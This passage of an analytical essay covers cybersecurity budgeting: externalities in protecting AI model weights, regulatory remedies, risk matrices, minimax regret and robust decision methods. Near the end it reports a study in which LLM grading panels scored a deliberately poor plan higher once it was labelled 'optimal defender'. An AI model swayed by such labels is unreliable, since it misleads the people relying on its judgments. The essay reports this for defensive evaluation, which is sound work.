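*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, 2015) extends the Gordon-Loeb investment model to losses that fall on outsiders. A company that cares only about itself counts only its own losses in L, the loss from a breach, but the best investment for society depends on everyone's losses.

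With the simple breach function from the section on payment fraud, the best spending z satisfies

az + 1 = √(avL).

If the loss to everyone is ten times the company's own, L rises tenfold and az + 1 rises by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of having its newest weights stolen in a year if it spends nothing extra on security. The theft would cost the laboratory $2 billion and outsiders $18 billion, and the first $25 million of extra security would halve the probability. These figures are invented.

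| Loss that the budget counts | Best extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected cost to the laboratory | Expected cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory's own | $25 million | 2.5% | $75 million | $525 million |
| Everyone's | $133 million | 0.8% | $149 million | $291 million |

Both cost columns include the spending. The larger budget saves society $234 million a year but leaves the laboratory $74 million worse off. A rival that spends only $25 million can put the difference into research. If the laboratory's own loss were $500 million or less, its extra spending under the formula would be zero, however much others stood to lose.

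Gordon and colleagues also showed that outside losses never justify raising the budget by more than about 37% of their expected value. Here the expected outside loss is $900 million, so the limit is about $333 million, and the actual increase of $108 million is well below it. The limit depends on the same assumptions as the original 37% rule. Applying it also requires an estimate of the outside loss, and people disagree most about the size of that loss.

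### The case for paying to prevent a rare catastrophe

Some people think $18 billion is far too low, because a stolen model might help somebody kill millions of people. Their argument for heavy spending runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model without safeguards could, now or soon, help cause a catastrophe that costs, say, $10 trillion.
2. There is some chance that somebody steals such a model and uses it that way.
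3. Better security lowers that chance.
4. The reduction, multiplied by $10 trillion, is worth more than the security costs.
5. So laboratories should spend heavily even if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

The arithmetic is right. The extra $108 million in the example pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 93,000, but nobody knows whether it does. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be worth $10 billion a year, and one of 1 in 10 million would be worth $1 million. No incident data can show which figure is closer, and anyone can make the fourth premise true by imagining a large enough disaster.

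A more specific reason to doubt the second premise is that the states best able to steal weights mostly have little to gain from a pandemic or a worldwide collapse, while the groups that might want one probably could not defeat level 4 security. Such a group could still obtain the weights if a state stole them and then lost control of its copy. This is possible, since the state may guard the weights less carefully than the laboratory did, but the extra step lowers the probability.

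Stolen weights also lose value quickly. The open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits within five months. Suppose a stolen model does $3 billion of outside harm for each month it outperforms every open-weight model, and that open-weight models lag by six months. A theft on the day training ends then costs outsiders $18 billion, while one four months later costs $6 billion. At the lower figure, the best budget in the example falls from $133 million to $75 million. A laboratory should therefore concentrate its protection on its newest model, starting before release.

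If open models soon catch up anyway, security mostly delays a catastrophe rather than preventing it. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, as the members of Project Glasswing did by fixing flaws in their own software. The gap between open and frontier models may instead widen. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, argues that American laboratories have made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones. Rivals who can't train on a model's outputs have more reason to steal its weights.

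Security slows research too. If access rules reduce researchers' output by 5%, a laboratory falls behind by about 18 days a year, and some of the lost work would have been on safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would have a security benefit, because Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal.

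These objections weaken the case for using an invented probability to justify whatever level 5 would cost, but the $25 million budget is still too small, even without counting a catastrophe. Removing spare copies of the weights and capping outgoing data are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. No one has published an argument for the second premise strong enough to justify an isolated data centre that slows every researcher.

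### Regulation, liability, public money and shared standards

The same invented laboratory can be used to compare the remedies.

| Remedy | Total extra spending on security | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Liability for a tenth of outside losses | $44 million | 1.8% |
| Unconditional public grant of $25 million | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Shared designs that make each dollar twice as effective | $23 million | 1.8% |
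| Regulation that requires the best level for society | $133 million | 0.8% |

If a laboratory had to pay for all the harm a theft caused, it would choose the right security budget by itself. In practice, victims would recover only part of their losses in court. They would have to show that their attacker had used the stolen model, which investigators often can't determine, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it "cannot do the job on its own".

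The grant in the table achieves nothing because the laboratory can cut its own spending by the same amount. Public money works better when the laboratory must keep paying its share, or when the money buys something the laboratory can't, such as intelligence about foreign spies. RAND's view that level 5 needs government help is a good argument for the second use. Taxpayers would be subsidising rich companies but would get most of the benefit.

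A shared standard lowers the cost of protection because each laboratory no longer has to design its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into requirements for AI data centres, though no laboratory has to adopt them. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes. In the table, cheaper protection helps about as much as the liability rule, even though the laboratory spends slightly less than before.

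Regulation can require every laboratory to adopt stronger security, which matters because a thief needs only one success. If three laboratories have equally good models and each has a 5% chance of losing them, the chance of at least one theft is 14%. If only one laboratory cuts its risk to 0.8%, that chance falls to about 10%, but if all three do, it falls to about 2%. One laboratory's improvement would help even less if the thief then targeted a weaker one.

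Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for strong security standards to protect weights. His November essay proposes that companies assess security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, with independent testing and embedded evaluators. Large laboratories can afford such rules more easily than small ones, so Anthropic has something to gain from them. That is a reason to limit the rules to the few companies whose models would be worth a state's effort to steal. Regulators can also require the wrong level of security or reward paperwork. The most promising combination is a shared standard, a law requiring frontier laboratories to pass outside audits against it, and liability for careless failures that the audits miss.

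A company that only rents access to a frontier model has no weights to guard and can't fix its supplier's incentives. But it can ask which of RAND's security levels an outside assessor has confirmed for the model before it renews a large contract. A laboratory that loses sales because of its answer has its own reason to spend more than $25 million on security.

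## Dividing one budget among these risks

A CISO who has studied payment fraud, software flaws, AI agents and encryption separately must still divide one budget among them. The Gordon–Loeb formula gives the best spending on one risk with a known probability, the cost–loss rule determines whether to act in one emergency, and Mosca's inequality sets a deadline for one migration. None of them helps much when directors disagree about whether the coming year will be ordinary or catastrophic.

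Published catalogues are the usual place to start. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a separate draft for security teams by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

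MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, especially agents, along with ways to mitigate them.

These lists are good for finding gaps. A team whose agents read outside email, but which has bought no protection against prompt injection, would quickly notice the omission when it read the OWASP list. But the lists don't specify how much to spend on each threat or control, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the first item deserves $50,000 or $500,000. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 workshop on the cybersecurity profile discussed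 more specific risk-based guidance. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page shows that the agency is still reviewing comments. Later drafts may include more guidance on priorities, but a national standard can't determine what one company's records are worth.

### Red, amber and green

Many teams fill this gap with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a colour in every cell. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says these matrices are popular because they are simple, they use traffic-light colours and people can fill them in with little or no data.

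The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which examined their mathematical properties. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. To see why, suppose a company calls a yearly probability "low" below 10% and "medium" from 10% to 50%, and calls any loss between $100,000 and $1 million "medium". A hazard with medium probability and medium loss is rated amber, and one with low probability and medium loss is rated green.

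| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake supplier invoice | 12% | $150,000 | $18,000 | Amber |
| Theft of customer records | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Green |
| Ransomware at a branch office | 49% | $990,000 | $485,000 | Amber |

The records theft is more than four times as costly as the invoice fraud but gets the safer colour. The invoice fraud and the ransomware share a colour, although one is 27 times as costly as the other.

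Cox also showed that the errors are worst when frequent harms are minor and rare harms are severe. A matrix can then lead to worse decisions than picking at random. Security risks often follow this pattern. For example, a company may lose a laptop every few months and its customer database once in twenty years.

Even a matrix that colours every risk correctly can't show how to divide a budget, because it leaves out what the controls cost and how well they work. If $20,000 would halve the amber risk of invoice fraud at a very large company, while $1 million would barely reduce a red risk, the amber risk should get the money first. *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a trade report on similar criticism by a researcher named Bratvold, says people in industry usually defend matrices as good communication tools. That may justify using colours to present the results once somebody has calculated how to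 divide the budget.

### Three ways to spend $1 million

Suppose a company has $1 million of new money for the coming year. It could spend everything on familiar crime, with more fraud monitoring and better email filters. It could buy AI-specific products, such as deepfake detectors, injection filters and automated defences against AI-run attacks. Or it could buy controls that work against many threats and keep some money back. This shared-controls plan might look like this, with several amounts taken from the earlier invented examples:

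| Purchase | Amount | Main risks it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second login step, separated networks and logs | $250,000 | Ransomware, stolen passwords, agents that exceed their task |
| Patching internet-facing systems within 24 hours | $150,000 | Exploits, whether a person or a model wrote them |
| Offline backups and practice at restoring them | $140,000 | Ransomware, agents that delete files |
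| Limits on what AI agents can reach | $60,000 | Prompt injection, agents that exceed their task |
| Call-backs and independent approval | $50,000 | Payment fraud, with or without deepfakes |
| Encryption inventory | $50,000 | Weakened ciphers, expired certificates |
| Reserve | $300,000 | Anything that turns out worse than expected |

The team then imagines three versions of the year. In the first, attacks change little. In "faster attacks", criminals use AI to carry out familiar attacks more often and more quickly. In "severe disruption", attacks overwhelm suppliers and shared services as well as the company. The table gives invented losses for the year in millions of dollars. Every plan costs $1 million, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

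| Plan | Little change | Faster attacks | Severe disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing threats only | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| AI-specific products | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Shared controls and reserve | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

A director who thinks the danger is mostly marketing might give the three scenarios probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. The expected loss from spending on existing threats only is then

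0.95 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 4.0 + 0.01 × 9.0 = 1.20.

An alarmed director might choose 10%, 20% and 70%. The same sum for every plan gives:

| Plan | Expected loss, dismissive forecast | Expected loss, alarmed forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing threats only | 1.20 | 7.20 |
| AI-specific products | 1.90 | 5.33 |
| Shared controls and reserve | 1.31 | 5.50 |

The dismissive director should prefer to spend on existing threats, and the alarmed one should prefer AI-specific products. Shared controls come within $200,000 of the best plan under each forecast. The dismissive director would give up about $700,000 by accepting the other's preference, and the alarmed one about $1.9 million. They can therefore agree to buy shared controls even though their forecasts differ.

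### Choosing the smallest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule, now called minimax regret, for choosing without probabilities. A choice's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available choice would have given. The team finds the lowest loss in each scenario (here 1.0, 2.4 and 6.5), subtracts it from every plan's loss in that scenario, and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

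| Plan | Little change | Faster attacks | Severe disruption | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing threats only | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI-specific products | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shared controls and reserve | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shared controls are the best choice under minimax regret. A more pessimistic rule, choosing the plan with the smallest worst loss, would select AI-specific products because their loss of 6.5 is the lowest under severe disruption. That rule ignores the other two scenarios. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues developed the first algorithms for using minimax regret in security games where the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. They chose it over worst-case rules because it is less conservative.

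An error of about 4% in one invented number could reverse this decision, though. If shared controls lost more than $7.3 million under severe disruption, instead of the assumed $7.0 million, their largest regret would exceed that of the AI-specific products, and the company should buy those products instead. Near $7.3 million, the two plans have almost the same largest regret, so by this measure a wrong choice costs little. A CISO should still tell the board that the plans are close.

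The main objection to minimax regret is that adding a bad option can change the choice between two good ones. Suppose somebody proposes running the whole business on isolated systems, with losses of 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. Nobody would fund this, since its regret in a quiet year is 4.0. But it lowers the smallest loss under severe disruption from 6.5 to 6.0, which raises the largest regret of shared controls from 0.5 to 1.0. The largest regret of AI-specific products stays at 0.8, so they become the minimax-regret choice. Before calculating regrets, the company can remove every option it would never fund, but a vendor who helps draw up the list can still influence the result.

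### When the effect of a control is uncertain

A company may also be unsure how well its controls work against a threat it understands. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) applies minimax regret to this problem. It represents a network as an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take towards a target, and gives each control a range of possible effectiveness.

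In one example, an intruder has two routes to the target and the company can afford two of four controls. One pair leaves the intruder a 30% chance of success, and another leaves 40%. If each estimate could be off by half, the first pair could be up to 2.25 times as risky as the second (45% against 20%), while the second could be up to 4 times as risky as the first (60% against 15%). The company should therefore still buy the first pair.

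Zhang and Malacaria measure regret here as a ratio instead of a difference. In the $1 million example, the largest ratio is 1.2 for shared controls and 1.8 for AI-specific products. The ratio for shared controls stays at 1.2 if the severe loss rises to $7.5 million, so they remain the preferred option, whereas measuring regret as a difference would reverse the choice. Measured as a ratio, an increase in loss from $1.0 million to $1.2 million is worse than one from $6.5 million to $7.5 million. A finance director should prefer differences, because the first increase means finding another $200,000 and the second another $1 million.

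They also tested a new method, which multiplies each plan's risks across all scenarios and picks the plan with the smallest result. On randomly generated networks, this lowered average risk by 5.8–11.6% compared with using the middle of each range. Minimax regret lowered it by 5.7–9.9%, though they think it may be too pessimistic. In the $1 million example, the multiplied risks are 36 for existing threats only, 35 for AI-specific products and 20 for shared controls. But this method gives the three hand-picked scenarios equal weight, which is in effect a forecast, and nobody has defended it.

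Where the controls sat made a much larger difference in their results. Buying the most effective controls without checking which routes they blocked left roughly three to six times as much average risk as the middle-of-the-range plan. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) used a different model and found that uncertain risk estimates changed which controls a company bought but hardly changed its final expected loss. Together these results suggest that a team should map the routes into its network before it spends weeks refining effectiveness scores. Both studies held the threat fixed, so they don't show how much it matters whether a team plans for a quiet year or for severe disruption.

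### Asking what would have to be true

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved agree on goals, options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a model of each plan under many combinations of assumptions.
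3. They search the results for the conditions that make a plan fail.
4. The decision-makers compare the trade-offs, improve the plans and repeat the process if necessary.

A water agency in Southern California used the method on its long-range plan, which missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. The failures came from three conditions combined: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of that rain reached underground stores, and climate affected imported water more than planners expected. Managers could then discuss that combination instead of arguing about climate change in general.

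The same approach works on the $1 million example. Rather than ask directors for the probability of severe disruption, the CISO calculates how high it would have to be to change the choice. AI-specific products lose $0.6 million more than shared controls if attacks change little or get faster, and $0.5 million less under severe disruption. Writing *p* for the probability of severe disruption, shared controls are better when

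0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 0.5 × *p*,

which means that *p* is below about 55%. Spending on existing threats only beats shared controls if the probability of little change is above roughly 90%. Between those limits, shared controls have the lowest expected loss.

The CISO can repeat the calculation for the figure that made minimax regret flip.

| Severe-disruption loss with shared controls | AI-specific products are better if the chance of severe disruption exceeds |
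| --- | --- |
| $7.0 million | 55% |
| $7.5 million | 38% |
| $8.0 million | 29% |
| $9.0 million | 19% |

So AI-specific products are the better choice only if shared controls work badly in a crisis and the crisis is fairly likely. The company can investigate how well shared controls would work itself, for example by practising a week without its main supplier. A full analysis would vary all nine losses at once, but the version above takes an afternoon in a spreadsheet.

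This makes the method well suited to a polarised debate. In *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, Lempert recommends starting from the range of opposing views, identifying which ones change the ranking of options, and looking for actions that work reasonably well across those views.

The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the futures. The water plan's failure in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody claimed that the cases were equally likely. If a team simulates mostly severe futures, it will usually conclude that it needs to plan for them. Attackers add a further difficulty because, unlike rainfall, they may respond to the company's plan.

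Security planners have used the method anyway. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of munitions a military should hold. *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction* (Ponnoly, Puthenveetil and D'Urso, 2024) proposed it for cyber disasters, which involve both deep uncertainty and an adversary. These examples show that planners can apply the method to security, but they don't show whether it reduces companies' losses.

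### A reserve with triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch and what to change in response to particular observations. The water agency's version included a check every five years on whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit. Adding these checks and corrections to the same early investments cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to 30. Extra early work on recycling and storage cut it only a little further, to 25.

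For a security team, the $300,000 reserve pays for the corrections. These triggers are examples for the invented company:

| Observation | Trigger | Planned change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly test with 200 fake payment requests | Staff approve 16 or more | Lower the transfer limit that day and spend $30,000 on training and automatic checks |
| The company's insurer reports claim frequency | Up by more than 25% in a year | Spend $100,000 on overnight monitoring |
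| Serious software flaws found in the past month | More than half still open after 30 days | Stop new scans and spend $80,000 on engineers to fix them |
| Test with 200 malicious invoices for an AI agent | The agent pays any of them | Remove its payment access that day |
| Official statements and published attacks on encryption | A standards agency names an algorithm the company uses as practically breakable, or somebody demonstrates a full attack | Start replacing it within 30 days, with $150,000 for the first systems |
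| End of the third quarter | Money remains in the reserve | Spend it on the oldest equipment in the encryption inventory |

The four paid responses would together cost $360,000, which is more than the reserve, so the plan also needs an order of priority. The encryption trigger is a specific event because there have already been general warnings. A trigger such as "concern about encryption increases" would have been met in December 2026, but the team would not have known from it which system to replace.

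Suppose staff normally approve 4% of fake payment requests, or 8 out of 200. With an alarm threshold of 11 approvals, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 18% of tests, and the company would be more likely than not to have at least one in a year of quarterly tests. With a threshold of 16, fewer than 1% of tests would cause a false alarm. If the approval rate really rose back to 10%, a single test would still catch it about 86% of the time.

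Money in a reserve also prevents nothing until the team spends it. Suppose $300,000 spent today would avoid $100,000 of losses if attacks change little and $900,000 if they get faster, and the probability of faster attacks is 30%. Buying now has an expected net benefit of

0.7 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 900,000 − 300,000 = $40,000.

If the company waits for a trigger and buys late, it might avoid only $600,000 of the losses from faster attacks. But it would spend the $300,000 only if attacks do get faster, which has a 30% chance, so waiting has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × (600,000 − 300,000), or $90,000. Buying now would be better if buying late avoided less than about $433,000 in losses. This calculation also assumes that the finance department won't take back unspent money in June.

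Adaptive plans work badly when harm comes before any signal. A thief who copies a database or a spy who records encrypted traffic may leave nothing to observe for years. Waiting for a trigger suits overnight monitoring, which a company can buy within weeks, but it works poorly for inventories and backups, which can't be made after the event that calls for them.

### Asking a language model to choose

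A CISO might reasonably hand the whole problem to an AI model. In *Structured but Fragile*, published in August, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how well that works. They drew attack graphs for seven kinds of attack, including ransomware and cloud abuse. For each kind, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok a budget and a list of controls, then compared the models' choices with the exact best answer from an optimisation program.

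On the four simpler graphs, the models' plans were close to the best. On the larger graphs, they were clearly worse than the best, but still better than simple rules such as buying the controls with the highest ratings.

The models were less reliable at judging plans. A panel of four models graded anonymous plans from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The researchers included a deliberately poor plan, which they labelled "optimal defender" in some runs.

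| What the panel had to do | Poor plan, no label | Same plan, labelled "optimal" | Best plan, no label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade risk reduction in words | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 |
| Grade general strengths and weaknesses in words | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 |
| Grade general strengths and weaknesses in numbers | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 |

When the instructions were vague and the grades numerical, the label alone raised the poor plan's average score above the best plan's. Brochures for security products are full of such labels. A team that pastes three vendors' proposals into a chatbot and asks for a score out of ten would be working under conditions close to those in the bottom row.

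Leaving out the attack graph caused a different failure. When the researchers also hid the names of the controls, the panel gave its highest average grade, 5.42, to the plan that bought the highest-rated controls. The best plan got 4.31. The same mistake left so much risk in Zhang and Malacaria's simulations, and a model can hardly avoid it without information about how the network is connected.

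The panel was also poor at recognising good work on hard problems. Claude's plans had the lowest risk of the four models', but the panel graded them lowest, mainly because it underrated them on the larger graphs.

The "best" plan is best only if the assumed effectiveness of every control is right, which nobody can check. The graders included ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and laboratories had released stronger models by December. Malacaria and Zhang also didn't give people the same test, so a human committee might be just as easy to mislead. A CISO can easily check a current model by submitting the same plan twice with different labels.

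Models did better when the researchers asked them to write a program that solves the problem. Every program that finished found the best answer, but ChatGPT's ran out of time on one of the 36 test graphs and Gemini's on seven. It is probably safest here for the team to supply the network map and its own ranges, have the model write the code, and check the result on a small case they can solve by hand.

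### Showing the board a range

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how registers of technology risks should feed into a single risk profile for senior leaders. It is hard to keep the uncertainty visible when condensing this detail to one page, because neither a single expected loss nor a red square on a risk matrix shows how uncertain the estimate is.

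A useful model is the 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Members didn't know how likely a large attack was. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack costing more than $40 billion and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. They plotted these two assumptions against each other and shaded the area where the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. At almost any other level of payment, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

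Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly, but RAND is judging its own work, and Congress no doubt had other reasons. A member could find their own beliefs on the chart and see what followed from them. A CISO can use one table to let directors do the same.

| If the year brings | Expected loss with shared controls | Extra loss compared with the best plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
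| Little change | $1.2 million | $200,000 |
| Faster attacks | $2.4 million | None |
| Severe disruption | $7 million, possibly $6–9 million | $500,000, possibly $0–2.5 million |

Below the figures, the CISO can replace most of a forecast with two sentences: "We would buy AI-specific products instead if you think severe disruption is more likely than not. If our crisis exercise shows losses nearer $9 million, a one-in-five chance of severe disruption would be enough for us to switch." Directors who disagree about AI can respond to these conditions without first settling who is right. The CISO should also explain that each figure is an average for that kind of year, so a single large fraud could make even a quiet year expensive.

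It may help to show the plans as A, B and C before saying which one the security team recommends. The board should then approve the triggers along with the budget and name the person who can release the reserve, because the CISO could otherwise have to wait six weeks for the next board meeting to use it.

Finally, directors should ask whether the company could survive the $9 million loss. If it couldn't, a difference of $200,000 in an ordinary year matters little. The company should use part of the $1 million to arrange insurance or credit, or to stop depending on the one system whose failure would ruin it, before dividing the rest.
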